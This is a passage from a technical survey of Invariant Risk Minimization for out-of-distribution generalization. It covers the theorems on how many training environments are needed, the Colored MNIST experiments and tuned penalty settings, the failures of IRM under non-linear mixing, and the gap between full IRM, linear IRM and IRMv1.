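- The input is X = S(Z₁, Z₂), where S is a fixed matrix that mixes the invariant features with spurious features Z₂. The spurious features may depend on Z₁ and ε in any way, and differently in each environment.
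- Some matrix recovers Z₁ exactly from X.
- The representation Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r, with r > 0. The rank is the number of independent features that Φ keeps.
- The training environments lie in *linear general position* of degree r.

Training environments are in linear general position if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and if, for every non-zero d-dimensional vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. The environments must therefore differ in enough independent ways. Two random halves of one dataset would fail because they have the same distribution.

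Under these assumptions, if one w is optimal on top of Φ in all the training environments, the resulting predictor is invariant across all allowed environments. To prove this, let v be the predictor's weights and v* the weights that compute γ·Z₁ from X. Substituting the equation for Y into the normal equations shows that Φ maps the vector E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε] to zero in every training environment. Since Φ has rank r, it maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero. If v and v* were different, general position would make the vectors from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions, so v must equal v*.

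Compared with the guarantee for invariant causal prediction, this one does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular interventions, and it allows the invariant features to be mixed up with the spurious ones. For an input with d = 10, the number of environments it needs is:

| Rank of Φ | d − r + d/r | Training environments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 − 1 + 10 | more than 19 |
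| 5 | 10 − 5 + 2 | more than 7 |
| 10 | 10 − 10 + 1 | more than 1 |

Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that higher ranks need fewer environments, because a representation of higher rank also discards less information. But correlations between the inputs and the noise limit the rank, because when v = v*, Φ must map E[Xε] to zero in every training environment. If the spurious features correlate with the noise in five independent directions, Φ can have rank 5 at most. Rank 10 is possible only if no input correlates with the noise, in which case ordinary least squares would find the invariant rule.

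### What the theorem leaves out

The IRM objective compares predictors by their training error and does not reward a high rank. In problems like these, IRMv1 trains a Φ with a single output, which corresponds to rank 1, the case that needs the most environments. Theorem 9 therefore does not guarantee that a learner with only a few environments will find the right solution. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a sharper count of the environments needed, based on the number of spurious features.

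The theorem doesn't use the training error either, and this matters in the three-variable example. The training environments there are never in linear general position of degree 1, however many values of σ² they include. The combination 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with Y in all of them, so a representation that returns only this combination makes the constant 0 an invariant predictor, and the theorem's conclusion fails. IRM still finds the right rule from two environments, because predicting Y from X₁ gives a lower training error than predicting 0.

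Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, given enough environments, general position holds for almost all choices of the matrices E[XXᵀ]. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) repeats this result when it assumes general position. But the exceptions can include environments that differ in only one respect, such as the value of σ².

The 2019 paper has no theorem for non-linear representations. Arjovsky and colleagues expected a similar argument to work, with each environment removing some of the remaining freedom in Φ, but they could not formulate a non-linear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. Arjovsky's thesis includes a theorem that assumes such a condition. The theorem requires more than q/p environments for a class of functions with q parameters and p features, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need over 10,000. Arjovsky calls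 the result "mostly illustrative".

### Simulated data

The first experiment enlarges the three-variable example by giving X₁ and X₂ ten dimensions each. Arjovsky and colleagues tried eight variants, which differed in whether a hidden variable influenced everything else, whether a rotation mixed the inputs, and whether the changing noise was in Y or in X₂. They trained with 1,000 samples and three environments, whose noise levels were 0.2, 2 and 5, and also used the third environment to choose λ.

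IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables, which kept its weights on the non-causal variables close to zero but left large errors in its weights on the causal ones.

The method did well with far fewer environments than the theory requires. With 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, Theorem 9 requires more than 12 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in many problems the expected label cannot match across even two environments unless Φ captures the causal features.

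### Colored MNIST

The second experiment became a standard test for the field. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label better than shape does, but only in training. Each image gets its label and colour in three steps:

1. Assign a preliminary label of 0 to the digits 0–4 and 1 to the digits 5–9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
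3. Flip the final label with probability p to get the colour, where 1 means red and 0 means green. The two training environments have p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and the test environment has p = 0.9.

Perfect recognition of the digits gives 75% accuracy in every environment, because a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped. Predicting from colour alone gives 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The label noise is essential to the design because it makes colour a better predictor than the digit in training, unlike the background in the cow example. More training data therefore does not help.

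Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 closed most of the gap between ERM and a network that never saw the colours, but it did not reach full invariance. For a given network output, the frequency of label 1 still differed somewhat between environments, mainly at extreme outputs, where there were few examples to learn from.

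Unlike Theorem 9, a theorem in Arjovsky's thesis explains why two environments are enough here. It covers problems in which a hidden cause determines a binary label up to noise, the label determines a binary effect up to noise, and the input is an invertible function of cause and effect. In Colored MNIST, the digit is the cause and the colour is the effect. Arjovsky proves that, for almost any two noise rates in the effect, the invariant representation with the lowest training error recovers the cause exactly, however flexible the network is.

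The thesis also says that *every* invariant representation ignores the effect, which is slightly too strong. If the two classes are equally common, whether the colour agrees with the digit is independent of the label in every environment, so a representation that returns only this agreement is invariant even though it uses colour. Only the training error rules it out, as with 2X₁ − X₂. The result also assumes that the expected labels match exactly, a stricter condition than the one IRMv1 checks.

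### The tuned settings

The Colored MNIST result depends on carefully chosen settings. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) lists the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues selected from 50 random trials. The penalty weight λ stays low for the first 190 passes through the data, then jumps to 91257.18613115903 for the rest of the 501. With these settings, Ramé and colleagues obtained test accuracies similar to the original ones, 65.6% for IRMv1 and 14.0% for ERM. When they removed the label noise and kept everything else, ERM did better, with 91.8% against 82.2% for IRMv1.

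The timing of the jump matters as well as its size. In *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), the original algorithm worked on Colored MNIST only if the jump came after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values, made the results consistent and removed the need for a jump.

Such settings are hard to find without seeing the test environment, because a colour-based classifier also performs well in the training environments. In a squared-error version of the experiment, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that choosing the model by its training-environment performance would give one that does notably worse in the test environment than a predictor that ignores the image. Later researchers have often kept the 2019 values. *DivIL* (2025) uses the same λ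 to all eleven decimal places. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRMv1 to text classification and separately analyses how sensitive its results are to λ.

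## How many environments are needed, and the failure in non-linear models, from 2020

Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a linear predictor that is invariant across sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all environments, but they left open what IRM returns when there are too few. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski answered this question in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, using a model of the data simple enough to solve exactly. When invariant and spurious features mix linearly, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. When they mix non-linearly, IRM can fail unless the training environments roughly cover all those that may occur.

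### The Gaussian model

Each example arises in four steps:

1. The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. The invariant features z_c, a vector of d_c numbers, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every direction.
3. The spurious features z_e, a vector of d_e numbers, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in every direction.
4. A function f mixes the features into the input, x = f(z_c, z_e). It is injective, which means that different features never produce the same input.

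Only μ_e and σ_e differ between environments. The learner has infinite data from E environments. Each example includes x and the environment it comes from, but not the features. For a photograph of a cow, z_c might describe the animal and z_e the background.

The best predictor that ignores z_e, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call the optimal invariant predictor, gives the invariant features the weights 2μ_c/σ_c². Its error is the same in every environment, whereas any predictor that relies on z_e can have a higher error in a new environment where the sign of μ_e is reversed. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than there are training environments.

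### Linear mixing

When f and the representation Φ are both linear, the IRM solution is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if E > d_e, except for degenerate choices of means and variances (Theorem 5.1 and its corollary).

With too few training environments, IRM can choose a predictor that relies on spurious features. Suppose there are two spurious features with variance 1 and two training environments, with μ_e = (3, 1) in one and (1, 3) in the other. The relation between each spurious feature and the label changes between environments, but the sum of the two features has mean 4y and variance 2 in both. A representation that returns z_c and this sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. If the labels are equally common and z_c is a single number with mean y and variance 1, using z_c alone gives an error of 16%, and adding the sum reduces this to about 0.1% in both training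 environments. IRM chooses the predictor that uses the sum because its training error is lower, but in a new environment with μ_e = (−3, −1), that predictor is wrong on 99% of examples.

The general construction uses a direction p in the space of spurious features for which p·μ_e = mσ_e² with the same constant m in every training environment. If p has length 1, the combination p·z_e has mean ymσ_e² and variance σ_e². The best weight for separating two such Gaussians is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 2m in every environment. Finding p means solving E equations in d_e unknowns, which is always possible if E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent.

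With d_e = 50 and E = 10, the representation can keep d_e + 1 − E = 41 independent spurious directions and still satisfy the constraint. Only one of them, p, affects the predictions. The other 40 are perpendicular to all ten training means, so they carry no information about the label in training and the classifier gives them zero weight.

The threshold in the theorem seems to be too low by one. Suppose one output of Φ is a·z_c + b·z_e, where a and b are vectors of weights. If the same classifier is optimal in every environment, then

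σ_e²·s − 2b·μ_e = t

in every environment, where the numbers s and t do not depend on the environment. The unknowns are s, t and the d_e entries of b, so it generally takes d_e + 2 environments to force b to be zero. The published proof gets by with d_e + 1 only by assuming a condition on the variances that cannot hold for exactly that number.

For example, let z_c again have mean y and variance 1, and let the one spurious feature have mean 3y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 5y and variance 2 in the second. The sum of z_c and the spurious feature has mean 4y and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 6y and variance 3 in the second. The best weight on this sum is 4 in both environments. Its training error is below 0.3%, so IRM selects the sum over z_c even though E = 2 and d_e = 1. The correction makes little practical difference, since finding 52 environments is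 about as hard as finding 51.

The predictor that defeats IRM need not use any invariant features. By Theorem 5.3, p·z_e alone has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where σ_e·m exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, provided that the labels are not too unbalanced. These two quantities measure how well each predictor separates the classes. In simulations with σ_e = 1, σ_e·m stayed close to √(d_e − E), while a typical value of ‖μ_c‖/σ_c is √d_c. With 50 spurious features, five invariant features and ten environments, these values are about 6.3 and 2.2.

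Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on data from the model with d_c = 3 and d_e = 6. Invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and spurious features allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. Over five runs, IRM performed like ERM with up to six environments. With seven or more, it performed much better than ERM when the correlations were reversed. It occasionally found the invariant solution with six environments, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that training can miss. The same could explain its success with seven, where a bad solution may not exist. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

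### Using more of the structure

IRM uses only the relation between the features and the expected label. In the Gaussian model, the whole distribution of z_c given the label is also the same in every environment, and methods that exploit this can work with fewer environments.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two such methods for linear mixing. ISR-Mean has these steps:

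1. In each environment, average all the inputs that have label 1.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between environments, using principal component analysis.
3. Remove those directions from the input.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

The invariant features contribute equally to every average, so any differences between the averages come from the spurious features. With d_e + 1 environments, the averages generally differ in all d_e spurious directions, and the method returns the optimal invariant predictor. The published count for IRM is the same, but this method needs no conditions on the variances and no non-convex optimisation.

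ISR-Cov compares covariances instead. The covariance of inputs with the same label is a fixed matrix from the invariant features plus σ_e² times another fixed matrix from the spurious features. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's removes the invariant part and reveals every spurious direction. Two environments are therefore enough if σ_e differs between them.

Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about d_e/k + 1 environments suffice for k classes. Their version for regression needs d_e + 1.

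Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop the assumption that spurious features have the same variance in every direction. In their model, the covariance of the spurious features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. Their method divides the training environments into groups and uses one group per round. It keeps the largest set of independent directions in which the covariance given the label matches across that group, and discards the rest. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious directions. With high probability, the number of rounds needed to leave only the invariant features grows in proportion to log d_e, and the number of environments grows at the same rate, apart from further logarithmic factors.

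Chen and colleagues prove that IRM still fails with random covariances when E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, because there is a purely spurious feature with the same optimal weight in every training environment. In their proof, each environment restricts the feature's weights to an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. When E = d_e, these ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points, so they must share another point besides the origin. ERM also fails in their model, because any linear classifier with high enough accuracy in every training environment has an error of at least one half when the spurious means change sign.

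The table gives the number of environments each method needs when d_e = 50:

| Method | Extra structure it uses | Environments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRM | None | 51 as published, 52 after the correction |
| ISR-Mean | Class means of the invariant features are fixed | 51 |
| The extension by Wang and Balasubramaniam, ten classes | Same, for every class | About 6 |
| Iterative feature matching | Covariances of the invariant features are fixed, those of the spurious features vary randomly | Grows with log 50 |
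| ISR-Cov | Same, but spurious variances differ only in overall size | 2 |

The lower counts depend on the assumption that useful features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which often fails. Suppose one hospital receives more severe cases of a disease than another. The probability of the disease given the symptoms may be the same in both, but the symptoms of patients who have the disease differ. IRM can still use the symptoms, whereas a method that makes this assumption may discard them as spurious. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments even in their own model, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it relies so heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues say it resembles ISR-Cov.

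On simulated data with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean reached the best possible error with six environments, and ISR-Cov did so with two when the variances differed. For real data, Wang and colleagues applied the methods to the features inside trained neural networks, a use the theorems do not cover. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, the lowest accuracy for any pairing of bird and background rose from 62.9% with ERM to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. Simply giving more weight to the rare pairings in training did better, at 87.7%.

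Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. Fifty nearly identical hospitals do reveal little. But their main result for shifts in the spurious means still requires at least d_e + 1 environments, because the differences between environments must cover all d_e spurious directions, and E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences.

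They also prove that computing the invariant feature can be infeasible even when two environments contain enough information to identify it. An exhaustive search finds the feature from a moderate number of samples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a problem that they assume to be hard. The hard part in their example is finding a few predictive variables among many others. This has little to do with spurious correlations, because the only input variable that depends on the environment is separate from these and easy to recognise.

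### Non-linear mixing

When Φ can be any function, each environment no longer removes a fixed number of degrees of freedom. Theorem 6.1 in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like ERM in other environments. To simplify, we take σ_e = 1 in every training environment.

Balls of radius √(εd_e), with ε > 1, are centred on each training mean μ_e and its mirror image −μ_e. If z_e lies in one of these balls, Φ returns only z_c. Otherwise, Φ returns both z_c and z_e. The final classifier applies the ERM weights to all the features. The combined predictor is therefore the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside.

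Almost no training example lies outside. With d_e = 100, a Gaussian distribution puts nearly all its points at a distance of about 10 from its mean, while a ball with ε = 2 has a radius of about 14. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) = exp(−12.5),

or about 4 in a million.

The IRMv1 penalty is at most proportional to the square of this bound, while using ERM outside the balls lowers the training loss by an amount roughly proportional to the fraction itself. The penalty therefore shrinks faster than the advantage as d_e grows. For any fixed penalty weight λ, this predictor can achieve a better objective value than the optimal invariant predictor once d_e is large enough. A learner would need a number of samples exponential in d_e to tell the two apart.

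Suppose the mean of the spurious features in a test environment is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e away from every training mean and its mirror image. Then the predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the test examples, where q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π). If the test environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the test error exceeds 0.975 − q. This error bound assumes that the ERM weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment.

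With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is below 0.0005, but the required distance is 44, about three times the radius of the balls. The true requirement is much weaker, because the proof overestimates the spread of the test data along a single line by a factor of √d_e. If the means are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, a new environment is typically about 14 away from each training mean. With ε = 2, most of its examples already fall outside all the balls. An ordinary new environment can therefore trigger the change to ERM, although the very high error also requires reversed correlations.

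Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. ERM already does well when new environments resemble the training environments, and the IRM solution can behave like ERM when they do not.

### The penalty or the principle

Theorem 6.1, as proved, applies to the penalty rather than the original constraint. Outside the balls, the best weights on z_e differ between environments, and Gaussian distributions give every region positive probability, so the constructed predictor violates the constraint, though only on a few examples in a million. A learner with infinite data that enforced the constraint exactly would reject this predictor.

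But the principle would fail in this model even with exact enforcement. Typical training environments in 100 dimensions barely overlap, so their examples form 2E separate clusters in the space of spurious features, one around each μ_e for label 1 and one around each −μ_e for label −1. A flexible representation can memorise each cluster's label and return only that label. It would almost always be right in every training environment, so its relation to the label would be nearly the same in all of them, and it would have a far lower training error than the invariant features. But the memorised clusters would not help it predict labels in a new environment.

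This shortcut can be made exactly invariant, and it does not even need the environments to be far apart. Suppose that the training environments have non-zero means and that no two of them are mirror images, with the same variance and opposite means. It then follows from a classical theorem by Lyapunov on the ranges of vector measures that, for any finite number of such environments, some region of the space of spurious features has these properties:

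- Label 1 gives the region a higher probability than label −1 does.
- Both probabilities are the same in every training environment.

A feature that records whether z_e lies in this region satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. Adding it to z_c lowers the training loss, so IRM with an unrestricted Φ uses both rather than the invariant features alone. No such region could exist if two training environments were mirror images of each other, because the spurious features of label 1 in one would have the same distribution as those of label −1 in the other. Without such a pair, no finite number of training environments is enough, so a guarantee requires restricting Φ or assuming more about the data.

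Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for the original two-level problem and set IRMv1 aside. They allow the same environments as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues: the distribution of the label given a part X₁ of the input is fixed, and everything else may change. For squared error, any solution of the IRM problem also minimises the OOD risk under four conditions:

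- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of X₁.
- Φ has more outputs than X₁ has dimensions.
- The density of the label given X₁ is continuous.

A similar theorem holds for classification with cross-entropy loss, with the last condition replaced by a requirement that every value of X₁ leaves at least two labels possible.

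The proof shows that a continuous representation can be invariant across all these environments only if it is a function of X₁. By the first condition, every representation that IRM may choose must therefore be a function of X₁. The best prediction is then the expected label given X₁, which also minimises the OOD risk.

Most of the difficulty is in the first condition, which assumes that invariance in training carries over to new environments. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody knows in general when this condition holds in their setting. It fails in the Gaussian model for any number of training environments, even without mixing. The squared length of z_e has the same distribution for both labels in every Gaussian environment, so it is invariant in training, but it can depend on the label in other allowed environments. This particular representation is harmless because it does not help predict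 the label in training. Still, the theorem does not apply to the Gaussian model, so it does not contradict the results above.

### Recovering the hidden features

Another response to non-linear mixing is to recover the hidden features before deciding which ones to use. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, call their method invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL). It has three phases:

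1. Train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress inputs into hidden variables and reconstruct them. The distribution of the hidden variables may depend on the label and the environment.
2. Use statistical independence tests to find which hidden variables cause the label. If two variables both cause it, they become more dependent on each other once the label is known.
3. Train a predictor on those variables. For an input from a new environment, search for the hidden variables that best reconstruct it, and give the causes to the predictor.

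Given infinite data, the first phase recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a simple transformation of each. The hidden variables must follow an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and their parameters must vary enough across pairs of label and environment. If k statistics describe the distribution, the theorem requires k + 1 such pairs. Lu and colleagues also prove that the complete method has the lowest possible OOD risk if the mixing function and the relation between the label and its causes stay the same.

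The number of environments needed again grows with the number of features. Each hidden variable needs at least two statistics, such as its value and its square for a Gaussian. With 5 invariant features, 50 spurious ones and two labels, k is at least 110, and it takes at least 56 environments to supply 111 pairs. A label with many possible values can reduce the number of environments, in principle to one. But the theorem requires every statistic's parameter to vary, so the guarantee does not cover the model by Rosenfeld and colleagues, where the variance of the invariant features never changes.

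The experiments are also less encouraging than the theorem. In one, the hidden variables are X₁ and X₂, the label equals X₁, and X₂ equals the label plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test environment. When a random neural network mixed the two variables, the average squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. All three did worse than always predicting 0, which would give an error of about 1 because the label has mean 0 and variance 1. When the mixing was linear or absent, ERM and IRM had test errors of 0.00, while iCaRL's was about 1.

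## The gap between the IRM principle and its practical form, 2021

Arjovsky and colleagues made IRM trainable by restricting the final predictor to a linear function of the features, and then to the single number w = 1. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Pritish Kamath, Akilesh Tangella, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro showed that this restriction can change the answer. They distinguish three versions of the method:

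- **Full IRM** requires the final predictor to be optimal among all functions of the features, in every training environment.
- **Linear IRM** requires it to be optimal only among linear functions. If Φ can be any function, this condition accepts the same predictors whether Φ has one output or many.
- **IRMv1** replaces the linear condition with a gradient penalty of weight λ. As λ grows, it approaches linear IRM, not full IRM.

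The ball construction in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* breaks the exact constraint on a few rare examples. The failure Kamath and colleagues found satisfies the linear constraint exactly, with infinite data and only four possible inputs.

### Two bits instead of an image

The four inputs come from a simplified Colored MNIST, in which two bits replace the image. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit and equals Y, except that its sign is flipped with probability α. X₂ stands for the colour and equals Y, except that its sign is independently flipped with probability β. Only β differs between environments, so X₁ is the invariant feature and X₂ is the spurious one. The loss is half the squared error.

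With the original Colored MNIST values, α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, linear IRM works. Like full IRM, it predicts 0.5·X₁, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment, compared with 0.5 for always predicting 0. ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits are 1 and −0.31 when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, so the sign of its prediction always follows the colour, X₂. In a test environment with β = 0.9, ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985.

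The result changes when the digit is more reliable. Let α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 in the training environments. The table gives the predictions for X₁ = 1; flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction.

| Predictor | Output if X₂ = 1 | Output if X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
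| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper prints 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the predictions it lists give 0.30. Linear IRM depends on the colour even more than ERM does and does worse in the test environment. Raising λ in IRMv1 moves the solution from the ERM row towards the linear IRM row, so a stronger penalty makes the predictor rely more on the spurious feature.

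However, ERM and both forms of IRM give predictions with the same sign as X₁ here, so all three classify 90% of examples correctly at any β and differ only in their confidence. Linear IRM can also have a lower test loss than ERM. If the training environments had β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, ERM's test loss would be 0.42, while linear IRM's would still be 0.38.

### Why the linear condition accepts too much

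All the predictors in the table have the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. For squared error, the linear condition that rescaling f must not reduce the loss is E[f·(f − Y)] = 0. With a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, this becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

Subtracting the equations for two training environments leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a, which gives the two predictors that full IRM also accepts. But there is another possibility:

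w₁ = 1/(2a), w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

For α = 0.1, these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, and the positive root gives the linear IRM row of the table. The formula, which Léon Bottou supplied to Kamath and colleagues, has a real solution with w₂ ≠ 0 only if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, so linear IRM works at α = 0.25. A similar failure occurs with logistic loss when α is below about 0.077.

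Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions. When w₁ = 1/(2a), the two terms that contain b are equal and cancel, so the predictor satisfies the condition for every β. Linear IRM picks the accepted predictor with the lowest training loss, which is the wrong one whenever the average β in training is below about 0.29, even with infinitely many environments.

Full IRM also requires the average label for each output value to be the same in every environment. Linear IRM's predictor does not meet this requirement. When it outputs 0.29, the average label is 0.38 at β = 0.2 and 0.50 at β = 0.25. The linear condition still holds because it only requires the errors, each weighted by the output and its probability, to sum to zero over all outputs. At β = 0.2 the prediction 0.96 is slightly too high and the prediction 0.29 is too low, and the weighted errors cancel exactly. They also cancel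 at β = 0.25 and at β = 0.9, even though at β = 0.9 the average label is 0 where the predictor outputs 0.96 and 0.98 where it outputs 0.29.

Calibration checks each output separately, requiring the average label to be v whenever the predictor outputs v. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proves that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment is also invariant across them. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated by adjusting its outputs, without increasing its squared error. In the two-bit failure case, penalising calibration error in each environment leaves only the constant predictor and the correct one. Wald and colleagues also trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST. Calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the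 IRMv1 penalty measured in the same training environments.

The algebra describes ideal solutions, but trained networks only partly reproduce the failure. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with 100 randomly chosen settings. On the original version, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On a version with the failure-case flip rates, the two did about equally well. For each method, the network with the best training objective had roughly the same test loss as always predicting 0. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

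In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report test accuracies on the failure version of 76.8% for IRMv1 and 73.3% for ERM, compared with 86.5% for a network given images without colour. The ideal ERM and linear IRM solutions would both reach 90%, so these gaps come from imperfect training, not from the extra solution.

### Invariant predictors with unequal losses

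Full IRM can also choose the wrong predictor, even when it correctly identifies every invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two features, X₁ and X₂, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone, so both rules are invariant. The relation between the label and the two features together changes across environments, so no invariant predictor can use both.

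A parameter θ, between −1/6 and 1/3, sets how often X₂ is 0, a value that gives no information about the label. The rule based on X₁ always has a loss of 0.47, while the rule based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the rule based on X₂. The loss of that rule approaches 0.5 as θ approaches 1/3, which is no better than always predicting 0. Using training error to choose among invariant subsets of measured variables can fail in the same way.

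A stricter definition would require the *joint* distribution of the label and the features to be the same in every environment. An invariant predictor would then have the same loss everywhere, and X₁ would be chosen. But no representation can meet this requirement if the label frequencies differ between environments.

Another option is to penalise differences in loss between environments. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that adding the variance of the losses to the IRMv1 objectives removes the extra solutions in every two-bit family, because the loss of those solutions depends on β. But equal loss is a good test only if the label is equally noisy in every environment, a condition that Arjovsky's three-variable example does not meet.

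Testing in a single new environment can also hide unequal performance. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tested methods in 19 Colored MNIST environments, with β from 0.05 to 0.95. IRM-Game, which trains a separate final predictor for each environment and averages them, was more accurate than IRMv1 at the usual test value of 0.9 but less accurate below 0.4. Its best and worst accuracies differed by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1.

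### When a few environments are enough

In the two-bit model, any two training environments determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. Kamath and colleagues showed that continuous variation of the environments with some parameter is not enough to guarantee this. In their counterexample, β first rises from 0 to 0.3 while α stays at 0.1, and then α rises towards 1 while β stays at 0.3. A learner that sees all of the infinitely many environments on the first stretch will conclude that X₁ is invariant. On the second stretch, X₁ becomes unreliable and eventually indicates the wrong label.

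It is enough for the probabilities to be *analytic* functions of the parameter, meaning that they equal a power series near every point. An analytic function that is constant on one interval is constant everywhere, which rules out such a change of direction. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments identify all the predictors that full IRM should accept. This is because the average label within each subset of inputs is either the same throughout the family or differs between almost any two environments, and there are only finitely many subsets.

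For linear IRM, the general proof needs infinitely many training environments, enough to fill a region of the parameter space. Even then, it shows only that the accepted predictors, which can include the bad extra solutions, stay the same on new environments. For continuous inputs, the proof for full IRM also needs infinitely many environments, and Kamath and colleagues did not know whether a finite number could suffice. The Gaussian model shows that a finite number is sometimes not enough, because its spurious regions are exactly invariant. A learner also cannot check from training data alone that future environments belong to the same analytic family.

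### Exact invariance and finite samples

Sampling noise makes the exact constraint almost useless. For example, linear IRM finds the correct rule in three two-bit environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In finite samples, however, the observed flip rates of X₁ might be 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. The best weights on X₁ are then 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498, so no single non-zero weight is optimal in all three environments. With these rates and similarly small errors in β, linear IRM returns the constant 0.

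IRMv1 tolerates the noise if λ is moderate. As λ increases, its solution stays close to the one for the exact environments and then jumps to 0. Kamath and colleagues therefore suggest increasing λ with the sample size, at a suitable rate. They also propose letting the final predictor in full IRM be slightly worse than optimal in each environment, but leave open how to train this version. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the link between calibration and invariance to predictors that satisfy both only approximately.

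In a large network, the penalty can instead become too easy to satisfy. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change with the multiplier w. A network that fits its training data closely therefore has a small penalty whatever features it uses. IRMv1 is still the form people typically use, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

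### Features that reveal the environment

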